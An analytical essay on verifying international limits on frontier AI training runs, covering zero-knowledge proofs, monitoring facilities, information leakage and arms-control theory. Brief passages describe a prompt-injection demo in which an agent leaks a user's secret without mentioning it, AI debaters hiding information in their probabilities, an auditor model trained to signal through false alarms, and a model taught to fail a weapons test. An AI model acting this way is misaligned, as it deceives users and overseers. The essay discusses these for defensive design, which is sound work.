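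The developing state first commits to its model and data, then expresses the computation as a huge set of equations. Checking them all would take too long, so the authorizing state asks about random combinations of them. If the developing state had faked a step, its answers would almost certainly be inconsistent. Extra randomness hides the model and data. Checking the proof is fast, but producing it takes the developing state an enormous amount of computation.

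The largest model in published proofs of training has 13 billion parameters. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved fine-tuning steps for models up to that size. The fine-tuning trained only a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a single AI chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. In their own test with a longer input, one step of the largest model took 327 seconds to prove.

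The illustrative model is nearly 400 times larger than that, and full training changes all its weights. If proving this run also took a thousand times as much computing as the training itself, proving all of it on the same cluster would take almost 250 years. Proving just one 10-second iteration each day would use as much computing as 12% of the cluster. After 90 days, those proofs would have only a 60% chance of catching a state that had falsified 1% of the iterations.

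Proofs for fine-tuning are getting more practical. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds. Its method then combines the step proofs into one proof of the whole run, which is about 4 megabytes and takes a laptop a fifth of a second to check. Without this, the authorizing state would have to check thousands of proofs.

Proofs of inference are further ahead than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that reportedly proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100. Cankaya calculates that with an older method, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passed, the authorizing state could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of a 200,000-chip fleet's work broke the rules. A state might therefore be able to use zero-knowledge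 proofs to check inference long before it could use them to check training.

Another option is to prove something about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the developer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then prove how well the model did. The main parts of the proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted. A state could use this to show that its model did badly on a weapons test without handing over the weights. But the proof wouldn't show how many FLOP went into training, or whether the developer had taught the model to fail the test.

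Proofs are also harder to use when a check depends on human judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that a check can't in general be zero-knowledge if it depends on an outside source, such as an expert's opinion. The check can be zero-knowledge if the source signs its answers, but the source still sees the questions. A biologist who had to decide whether some training data was dangerous would have to see it, and both states would have to trust the biologist.

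### Whose building?

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes doing the checks in a neutral data centre that the states build, maintain and guard together. Neither state could see the data inside. The developing state's data centres would produce the commitments, using attestation features in existing chips or devices attached to the network. Using both would give two independent checks. The authorizing state could also bring tests that it kept secret from the developing state.

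A single neutral site might be easier to guard than a separate facility in every data centre, but the state developing the AI would have to let its most valuable data leave its buildings, even if only in encrypted form. Cankaya's default plan doesn't allow that. Separate facilities create more places where something can go wrong, and each holds model weights and training data next to a computer that the rival controls.

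Both kinds of facility need people to guard them. Cankaya suggests inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch each other, and sensors to detect radio or sound signals. The auditing facility needs stricter rules than the main data centre, because a leak of even a few bits could matter.

Military work would be especially sensitive. The Oxford report recommends research into data centres in shipping containers, which both sides could inspect before the owner moved them to a secret location. It also says that researchers still need to work out a realistic plan for the neutral data centre. By contrast, it estimates that engineers might design, build and install the network devices after as little as several months of focused work.

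### What the pilots are testing

Amodo's single-rack pilot combines network taps with recomputation on Nvidia H200 chips. It uses a method called DiFR, which looks for statistical differences between the original and recomputed results and doesn't need an exact match. The company is also working on hashing network traffic, wiping memory and analysing power use.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. The test is therefore more demanding than one a company could run on its own product, although the team may not have a state's resources.

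Amodo's description of the two projects gives no detection rates or costs. A test on a few racks can show whether the parts work together, but probably not whether taps can keep up with the traffic of a large training run.

### False alarms and the bill

A failed check doesn't show whether someone cheated. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and that the checking software can misjudge an unusual case. If honest work failed one check in 10,000, the 9,000 checks during the illustrative run would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The agreement could soon collapse if the authorizing state treated every alarm as a violation, but if it routinely accepted malfunction as an excuse, a cheating state would claim malfunction too.

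Cankaya recommends that the two states measure typical errors beforehand and agree on a series of investigations, each disclosing more than the last. An equipment fault might therefore force the state developing the AI to reveal more, even if it is honest.

Cankaya's targets are for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the illustrative cluster, with $15 billion worth of chips, those limits would be $1.5 billion and $150 million. The 17,400 chips needed to repeat 100 iterations a day would cost about $520 million, excluding taps, buildings and guards.

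The states could save money by checking fewer iterations. If they checked 25 a day, the chips would cost about $130 million, and the authorizing state would still have almost a 90% chance over 90 days of catching a developer that had falsified one iteration in a thousand.

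## What still leaks when the attestation works?

Suppose the chips, taps and proofs all work, and the rival receives a single valid statement that the illustrative run used fewer than 5×10^27 FLOP. The rival also knows when the statement arrived, how many others came before it, and what its own satellites and informants have reported. The residual leakage is whatever the rival can infer from all this.

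### What a privacy proof covers

To prove that a protocol is private, cryptographers list what the verifier may learn, then show that the protocol's messages reveal nothing else. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a zero-knowledge design for commercial AI services, has a fairly long list. It includes the amount of hidden reasoning behind each answer, the dates of model updates and a public log of outages. A foreign intelligence service would want the update dates and the outage log, but disclosing them is consistent with the privacy proof.

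Some information leaks only because the designers have not yet found a way to hide it. In *TeleSparse* (2025), a system for private proofs about neural networks, anyone who checks a proof needs a verification key that reveals what share of the model's weights are zero.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes proofs that keep a training run private except for certain claims about it, such as the compute consumed, the training regime and the filters applied to the data. The rival would still learn what those claims state, however well the proof hides everything else.

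An attestation can reveal more when combined with what the rival already knows. Daley accepts that a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol can, under stated assumptions, limit what its own messages reveal, but notes that cooperative safeguards can't control what an intelligence service infers from other sources. Suppose a statement dated 30 May confirms that a run of more than 10^27 FLOP has just finished. If only two campuses in the country have enough chips, and electricity data show that one was half idle all spring, the rival can work out that the run took place at the other. Better cryptography wouldn't have prevented this, because the statement didn't mention a location.

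### When reports arrive, and how many

Daley warns that a sequence of aggregate attestations may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. For example, a cluster might sign a statement after each large job. If statements arrived about every two weeks through the winter, then none came from the end of February until June, the rival could reasonably guess that the laboratory had finished a series of medium-sized experiments and committed its chips to something much bigger.

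The rival can learn something from the number of messages even if it can't read them. Cankaya's network taps send the rival a stream of hashes. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the rival can count them to see how busy the servers are. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, discloses the length of a log to anyone who receives evidence from it. *FlashProve-Next* avoids part of the problem by leaving out a total count of requests.

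### Many small answers

A threshold claim shows only that a run's total compute was below some limit, but a rival that gets several such claims can work out the total. Suppose the rival knows that a run used between 1.0×10^27 and 9.9×10^27 FLOP. It asks whether the total was below 5×10^27, then, if so, whether it was below 2.5×10^27, and so on, roughly halving the range each time. Seven questions are enough to find the total to two significant figures.

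Reports during a run can have the same effect. If the cluster reported each time the illustrative run passed another 10^27 FLOP, the reports would come about 29 days apart, and the rival could calculate that the cluster was performing about 4×10^20 FLOP per second. Given the number of chips, it could also calculate their utilisation, which the signed statement was supposed to hide.

Rowstron (2026) built a prototype that limits this kind of questioning, described in *Agentic Witnessing*. An AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron used it to check five properties of the published code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. A questioner could eventually recover a whole secret by asking about one binary digit at a time, so the owner limits the number of questions per session.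 With a limit of 40 questions, for example, a session can leak at most 80 bits, because each answer is one of four options and carries at most 2 bits.

Rowstron argues that this makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit encryption key. That is true within one session, but at one bit per question, seven sessions would be enough. A treaty would therefore also need to limit the total number of questions, and probably include a list of permitted ones.

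Longer answers are riskier, even when they are honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a procedure in which AI systems argue in front of a less capable judge. A debater has to give fairly accurate probabilities to win, but it has some freedom in choosing the exact numbers and can use small deviations to pass on information about something the judge never asked about. In the paper's mathematical model, the leak in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the final verdict remains correct.

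A check for persistent deviations narrows this channel, but it gives the verifier more work and limits only the type of leak that Holland and colleagues studied. For mutual approval, this is a reason to release only the verdict and keep the auditor's explanation inside the facility.

### When a check fails

Attestation can't easily hide outages, because it relies on missing reports to reveal tampering. In Cankaya's design, a state that disabled the rival's monitors would give itself away when the expected hashes stopped arriving. The hashes would also stop if an honest state had a power cut.

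False alarms can expose more than outages do, because someone has to investigate them. Scher and Thiergart warn that when software screens what users ask a model and what it answers, it may be difficult to examine the flagged cases without leaking sensitive information. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a developer could avoid revealing its real workload by building a small, harmless example that sets off the same alarm. This would show that the alarm can be wrong, but not that it was wrong in the case under investigation.

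A rival could also use a deliberate false alarm to get information out. The forum post *Auditor in a Box* describes an open-source tool in which an AI model inspects private data and can release as little as one bit per run or per week. In the opening comment, a reader imagines that one side supplies a model that the other side can't inspect. The supplier could train the model to report a violation whenever it sees a particular training technique. The accusation would fail on appeal, but by then the supplier would know that the other side was using the technique.

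The same trick might work in Cankaya's auditing facility, where the rival's computer could falsely report a mismatch. The commenter proposes using five models from five countries and releasing only the majority's verdict, so that at least three would have to collude. Cankaya's recommended minimum of three computers would give similar protection under a majority rule. But if all the computers have to agree, any one of them can send a signal by blocking the verdict.

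### An upper bound in bits

A message that picks out one of *N* possibilities carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information on average, and it carries that much only when all the possibilities are equally likely.

| What the rival receives | Calculation | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no verdict | log₂ 2 | 1 bit |
| The day of the year on which a verdict arrives | log₂ 365 | 8.5 bits |
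| A request naming one of 16 size classes and one of 52 start weeks | log₂ (16 × 52) | 9.7 bits |
| A yes-or-no verdict every day for 90 days | 90 × 1 | 90 bits |
| A power meter with two 8-bit readings a second for 90 days | 2 × 8 × 7,776,000 seconds | About 124 million bits |

A verdict can therefore reveal much more through its date than through its content.

Real messages usually carry less information than these limits allow. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a program that checks a random 64-bit password. Each check could reveal 1 bit, but almost every guess is wrong, so the average is about 3.5×10^-18 bits. If the rival is already 99% sure that a run will pass, the verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average. The power meter's readings would also carry far less than 124 million bits, because each reading is usually similar to the one before.

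Such limits protect large secrets well, since even 124 million bits would be only about 0.0003% of the illustrative model's weights. They protect small secrets much less well, because revealing whether a record run has begun takes only one bit, and that bit might matter more to the rival than three months of power readings.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains why a small leak can do so much harm. It builds on a problem that the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1973. A program that processes a customer's confidential data and then sends a bill to the program's owner could hide some of the data in the amount charged. Lampson advised reducing the capacity of any hidden channel that nobody could remove.

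Schroeder de Witt argues that capping the number of bits a program can leak reliably limits the harm only if the program isn't strategic, it can't coordinate with the recipient on what to leak, or the cap is too low to convey the most damaging fact. An ordinary program has no reason to pick out that fact, but one that can reason strategically may leak it if the program and the recipient both understand which fact matters.

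The rival's computer in an auditing facility would probably fail all three tests. The rival's engineers write the computer's software, so they can decide in advance that a false alarm will mean "this run uses the technique we care about", a message that takes only one bit to send.

### Records that outlast the agreement

A power log that seems too blurred to reveal anything in 2027 may become informative once the rival has better AI systems and thousands of similar logs from its own data centres. The rival could also reread the log after the model's release, when it knows much more about how the developer trained the model.

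Hashes are usually safer to hand over than logs, but if a FLOP total between 1.0×10^27 and 9.9×10^27 is rounded to two significant figures, the rival could still find it by hashing all 90 possibilities. The usual defence is a salt, a secret random number that the state adds before hashing. *PCM* notes that anyone who obtains the salt can test guesses again. The rival could keep the hashes and steal the salts years later, so the developing state would have to guard its salts for as long as the totals remained sensitive. The state also can't take back the content of any commitment it reveals during an investigation.

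### What filterability would require

Daley proposes a requirement called "filterability" to address these problems. The agreement should use technical and institutional means to separate the compliance claim from everything else, instead of relying only on an inspector's promise to ignore irrelevant information. The inspected state should also be able to verify what the monitoring channels collected, retained and disclosed.

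Daley wants the technical body to specify what each mechanism can reveal to a stated type of adversary beyond the compliance claim. The body should then test whether the mechanism leaks information when someone repeats questions or combines the answers with other data. It should also limit how long anyone keeps the data, and give the inspected state evidence that the state can audit.

There is some evidence that designers can measure and reduce leakage. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that did both in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that it doesn't establish filterability for a whole agreement facing a hostile state. That caution seems right, because a hostile state could combine what it learns from many tasks over several years with its own intelligence. Daley says it is conjecture whether monitoring of frontier computing could meet the requirement against such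 an adversary.

Shiina and colleagues built something close to the auditable record that Daley wants, though for users of AI services. Their system declares every outgoing disclosure before sending it. In their demonstration, a malicious instruction on a web page tricked an AI agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address, and the agent's answer didn't mention the disclosure. The user could still find it afterwards in the declarations. A developing state could use the same approach to check what had left an auditing facility, but it would often discover a leak too late to prevent the damage.

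*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is at the opposite extreme. Under the draft, the joint technical body "does not filter or withhold information" from either government, so no one can hold back irrelevant details.

### Remedies and what they cost in detection

Several remedies hide the timing of a run. They would achieve little if a licence request had already disclosed the start date, so they suit a quota or a standing limit better.

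If reports are due on fixed dates, a report's date reveals nothing, but the rival may wait longer to discover a violation. Suppose the cluster reports at the end of each quarter and the limit is 2.5×10^27 FLOP. The illustrative run, which starts on 1 March, would still be within the limit on 31 March. It would break the limit in mid-May, but the rival wouldn't find out until the next report on 30 June, a month after training had finished. Daley argues that if a run is detected under an agreement only after someone has trained and copied the model, the agreement provides information but not a warning.

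A daily report would avoid most of that delay. To hide the start of a run, the state would have to send a report even when nothing was running, and all the reports would have to look the same. *FlashProve-Next* keeps its proofs in containers of a fixed size for a similar reason. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, though the prototype doesn't do this.

Daily reports make outages more obvious because the rival notices any missing report. The two states could agree on regular maintenance days when no report is due, but nobody would check the chips on those days. With one such day a month, half a million chips working at the pace of the illustrative run could perform about 4×10^26 FLOP a year unobserved.

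Rounding hides the exact size of a run. If each of the 16 size classes covered a doubling, starting at 10^26 FLOP, the illustrative run would fall in the class from 1.6×10^27 to 3.2×10^27. But the rival can't object to any change within a class, so a state could get approval for a run of 1.7×10^27 FLOP and then make it 88% larger.

An instrument that never records the detail is safer still. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, notes that analog sensors give a noisy, coarse picture of a data centre, which can be an advantage between states worried about leaks. But a meter that averages over a full second can miss about two-thirds of training runs.

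Batching combines many detailed records into one general claim. In the system Petrie and colleagues propose, processors attached to the chips would collect low-level receipts and report only the minimum that the rival needs. This works only if the processors can judge compliance automatically. If they can't, a representative of the rival might read the receipts in a controlled room and take away only what they remember. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could eventually do this job, with much stronger guarantees that it would share only its conclusion. If a batch fails, however, the rival won't know which run caused the problem and may demand details of all of them.

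Limiting the number of questions can make falsified records harder to detect. If a state has falsified 1% of its records, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false one, whereas 40 checks have only a 33% chance. The two states could avoid much of this problem by limiting the number of answers instead. The facility could make all 300 checks and release one combined verdict, which would still carry at most 1 bit of information.

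Limits on retention are hard to enforce because the rival can't prove that it has kept no copy. If the rival did delete its records, it couldn't recheck them with better methods or notice a slow pattern of cheating. Cankaya's plan is more practical because the rival can challenge old records while holding only their hashes.

A fault budget would allow a certain number of failed checks before an investigation begins. Honest faults would expose less, but each tolerated failure could still carry a hidden bit, or more if the rival also saw when it happened. A 90-day run with up to three failures, each on a different day, has 121,576 possible failure patterns, enough to encode almost 17 bits. If the facility reported only whether the total had exceeded three, the rival would learn at most 1 bit.

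Tolerating failed checks lowers the rival's chance of detecting a violation, and the drop is much larger for small violations. Suppose the rival makes 100 checks a day throughout the run and tolerates three failures. Ignoring honest faults, its chance of catching a state that had falsified 0.1% of its records would fall from 99.99% to about 98%. If the state had falsified 0.03%, the chance would fall from 93% to about 29%.

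## Does the exposure outweigh the value of mutual approval?

A state that accepts the exposure mainly gains better evidence that its rival isn't secretly training a larger model. Political scientists have studied the same exchange in arms control, and their main finding is that rivals often can't find a level of openness that both will accept.

### Enough openness, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, when arms races are expensive and both should usually be better off sharing the savings. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But the inspectors will also see things that would help their own side in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

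In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it, though they show that similar results hold when both can arm. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- Transparency: the monitoring state is likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
- Security: the monitoring state doesn't learn so much that it would do better to break the agreement and exploit its knowledge.

The agreement can therefore work only if

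minimum openness ≤ actual openness ≤ maximum openness

If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of openness will do.

The model also gives a formula for the minimum. In a simplified version, which ignores the lower value of future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

*R* × [*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)] ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

Here *d* is the chance that the monitoring state detects the cheating in a given period, and *s* is the chance that the secret project succeeds in that period. *G* is how much better off the cheating state would be if it succeeded than if it were caught, and *c* is the cost of the project. *R* is the reward for complying, which the cheating state loses if the monitoring state detects the project or if the project succeeds, because success reveals it.

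As an invented example, suppose *s* is 20%, *c* is 4 and *R* is 20. The chance of detection then has to be at least 25% if *G* is 60, and at least 75% if *G* is 100. If the security condition rules out any openness that would give more than a 50% chance of detection, the two states could reach an agreement when *G* is 60, but not when it is 100.

For AI, *G* is large if one secret training run could give a state a decisive lead, and *s* is large if better algorithms allow a small hidden cluster to carry out such a run. The authorizing state could exploit what it learned by stealing the finished weights, sabotaging the run or rushing to start one of its own.

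States can avoid the trade-off if their own intelligence services can detect cheating well enough. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and were hard to hide. Satellites might similarly be enough to check a limit on the number of very large AI campuses. But satellites can't show which training runs a campus is carrying out, so approving individual runs requires states to cooperate and face the trade-off.

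In Coe and Vaynman's starkest example, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, largely because the palaces and security office they wanted to examine also kept Saddam Hussein safe. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear the inspections. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. A government that refused to open a data hall used by its intelligence agency could face the same suspicion.

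Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off sometimes blocked agreements in each of the arms races they examine. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that arming.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point to two properties to explain why some technologies are easier to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else the inspectors will see.

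They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. A few of them show the pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern spacecraft: almost no agreements |

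Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Only close inspection could establish what the spacecraft was for, and the Americans thought such inspections would reveal too much.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Inspectors might need to study a system's inner workings to tell whether its purpose is military, and what they learned could apply to many other systems. This is a forecast, though. Their study of 24 cases did not include AI because it left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely improve other weapons.

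The paper is also specifically about military uses of AI. A limit on the size of training runs applies to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors would only have to tell training from other work, which instruments can already do fairly well in tests. Approval based on size alone may therefore avoid half of the problem. If the rival wants to stop weapons models in particular, inspectors would also have to tell military runs from civilian ones.

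Exposure is harder to avoid when facilities are shared, because one campus may serve customers, researchers and spies. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that governments start keeping AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, so that later inspections will expose less.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with such technologies rather than which ones they possess. That would expose much less, but a state could respond only after the harm was done, whereas the main attraction of regulating training runs is advance warning.

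### Reasons to refuse

A leading state's advantage depends partly on what its rival doesn't know. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that a leader may turn down even joint safety research if it would help the other side catch up. A licence request could help the rival more directly, because it gives advance notice of the next model.

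Baker and colleagues distinguish between declaring which chips a state owns and declaring how it uses them. They consider ownership data less directly useful to an adversary. Full declarations of use would contain a laboratory's models and algorithms, its most valuable property. A rival that wants detailed reasons before it approves a run is asking for information about use.

A weak state may have just as much to hide. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty worried that inspections would show some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it. A government whose chips keep failing, or whose allies overestimate its AI programme, might refuse inspections for similar reasons.

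A rival also keeps what it has learned after an agreement ends, as the United States and Russia did when New START expired in February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, notes that the expiry ended the last binding transparency framework for the two countries' strategic nuclear forces. A leading state that expects an AI agreement to end the same way could reasonably choose to rely on its spies and keep its plans secret.

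### Reasons to think the risk is manageable

Baker argues that, with the right preparations, the secrecy problem in AI would be no worse than problems that states have already managed in nuclear arms control. Under New START, inspectors counted the objects on the front of a missile through a soft cover that hid their technical details. Under other nuclear agreements, host countries have checked inspectors' equipment on arrival and allowed video cameras that can't transmit live pictures.

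The International Atomic Energy Agency has reported no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure of its inspection data since 1970. This is encouraging, but the agency was describing its own record, and a careful spy would leave no evidence.

Baker also notes that START allowed a state to suspend nearly all verification in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces. An AI agreement could similarly let a state that feared an attack stop reporting where its training runs were taking place. But its rival would then lose track of those runs just when both governments were most nervous.

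The weak point is still that these preparations include inspection technology that nobody has finished building.

*Verification for International AI Governance* is more confident about that technology. A perfect version would let a state prove that all its computing had followed the rules without leaking anything else, which would in theory remove the trade-off altogether. Harack and colleagues, who wrote it, accept that no real system will be perfect. But they deliberately make the problem hard for themselves by assuming that:

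- developers can spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency
- algorithms may improve rapidly
- armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work
- future treaties may have to cover that work too.

They allow for all of this when they forecast that verification could be ready within a few years, but add that it depends on political will.

Such technology would still do much more to protect code and weights than to hide the timing of a run.

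### The case for being seen

A government that knows little about its rival's AI programme has to plan for the worst. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that rumours alone can make a state fear that its rival is about to endanger its security. Daley argues that limited monitoring on both sides could reduce the harm from surprise, including the cost of an emergency programme to catch up, even if neither side slows down.

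There is some precedent for a state gaining from being watched. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But according to Vaynman and Volpe, they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The country being overflown can inspect the aircraft and its sensors before each flight.

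Coe and Vaynman's model largely excludes this benefit because they assume that a state would release any information that helped it, with or without a treaty. That assumption seems too strong for AI. Beijing could announce that its next training run will be modest, but Washington would have little reason to believe it without some way to check.

In the formula, the value of warning would increase *R*, the reward for complying. If it raised *R* from 20 to 25 in the harder example, the required chance of detection would fall from 75% to 55%. Precautions and privacy technology raise the maximum chance of detection by making more openness safe. They would then have to raise it from 50% to only 55%, instead of 75%. So a government could find these measures sufficient together even if it doubted that any one of them was sufficient alone.

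### Will the lead last?

Much of the disagreement is about how much a lead in AI is worth. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and a month's notice of its next run lets the rival bring its own run forward by a month, shrinking the lead to five months. If the lead tends to pass back and forth between rivals, this loss is tolerable, because today's leader will eventually want the same notice from its rival. But if a six-month lead is enough to secure permanent dominance and a five-month lead is not, giving notice could deprive the leader of that dominance.

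Daley therefore thinks that an exchange of warnings is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will become durable.

Daley is probably right that a confident leader would stay out of an agreement even if better technology removed the exposure. Coe and Vaynman's model seems to contradict this. In it, two rivals would always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. But the model assumes that the monitoring state offers concessions in exchange for compliance and can withdraw them if it detects cheating. It is hard to imagine what Beijing could offer Washington to give up permanent dominance, or vice versa.

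Privacy technology matters more for a leading state that has doubts. Neither government can know how long a lead will last, so they will probably find it easier to agree while each still thinks it might fall behind.

### Does one side expose more?

If both governments filled out the same form, China would mostly reveal secrets about location and scale, while the United States would mostly reveal who uses which building.

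Coe and Vaynman describe a similar imbalance in the Cold War. Washington believed that American openness gave Moscow an advantage, because Moscow could learn so much without inspections, so the Americans tended to favour inspections and the Soviets tended to resist them. The United States and China may repeat this pattern over the location of data centres. But American laboratories also keep their methods secret, so Washington should not be expected to welcome inspections of everything.

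Unequal exposure doesn't have to prevent an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, each side only has to prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it. The United States might reveal more about its methods than China does and still consider the exchange worthwhile if it reliably learned of Chinese runs that its satellites can't identify.

Governments can also reduce the imbalance. Baker recounts that many countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. The side with more to gain from an AI agreement could similarly open extra sites or report in more detail.

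A secretariat that shared only its verdicts could also reduce the imbalance, but Coe and Vaynman warn that spies could infiltrate it, as they did the inspections in Iraq.

### Does early knowledge calm a rival or help a saboteur?

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states discourage each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so a cyberattack that made one perform badly could be mistaken for bad luck. A rival that knew the start date from a licence request would have time to prepare such an attack.

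Secrecy is also dangerous, because deterrence by sabotage works only if states can see each other's progress. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the visibility of AI projects among its open research questions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very hard to sabotage quietly, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. A hidden and well-defended project might therefore be more likely to provoke a war than one the rival could watch.

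Whether a licence request calms the rival depends largely on what the rival expected. A request for 3.1×10^27 FLOP would relieve a rival that had feared a run of 10^28, but alarm one that had expected 10^27. The West German example is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. West Germany could show that it had no weapons programme, whereas a state that requests a licence announces that it intends to carry out a very large run. The power to refuse a licence would at least give an alarmed rival an alternative to sabotage.

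The facts that calm a rival are also mostly different from those that help a saboteur. A rival that fears a secret leap in capability wants to know roughly how large the run is and whether it stayed within the limit, while a saboteur wants to know the building, the power supply and the exact dates. A request that gave only the run's size class and starting quarter could provide much of the reassurance and add fairly little to what satellites already show. For a government that doesn't expect a decisive lead, disclosing that much looks better than disclosing nothing. The case for disclosure gets much weaker if the rival also insists on seeing the code.

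### How fear of spying and fear of cheating feed each other

A narrow request may not stay narrow. Coe and Vaynman treat the limits on openness as fixed while two states bargain, but Daley argues that attempts to protect secrets can push up the demand for access:

1. A state fears that its rival will infer too much from its records, so it hands over less.
2. The rival becomes less sure that the state is complying.
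3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's own country use this doubt to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires closer access, which makes the state more afraid of spying.

Suppose China replaced a detailed power log with a daily one to hide the rhythm of its training runs. An American senator could point out that the daily log might also hide a small secret run among the chips serving users. If Washington then asked for readings from every chip, it would be asking for more than the original log revealed.

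AI can make this worse. Better AI analysis might let Washington recover some of the missing evidence from the daily log. But Beijing couldn't tell how much else Washington was learning from the log, so it would have to assume the worst and might withhold that too. Better algorithms also add to the doubt about compliance, because they let a smaller secret run produce a dangerous model.

Daley bases the third step on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions that would make cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult cheating would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Science alone couldn't settle how much risk a government should accept. Training runs spread across many small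 sites could cause a similar dispute.

Daley's loop is plausible but unmeasured, and some forces work against it. Better analysis also lets a state learn more from its own satellites, which may reduce its need for the other side's records. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the first limits on long-range missiles possible in 1972, after talks on a similar freeze failed in the 1960s.

Reciprocity also limits exposure, since a government has to accept whatever access it demands. In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, Washington at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it couldn't accept them itself. Soviet leaders became more relaxed about inspections once they decided that their military objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

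Daley's main remedies are filterability and joint testing before negotiating positions harden. For the joint tests, experts from both sides would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, let independent teams repeat the tests, and report how uncertain the results were. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds for AI, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises that measure what each system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.
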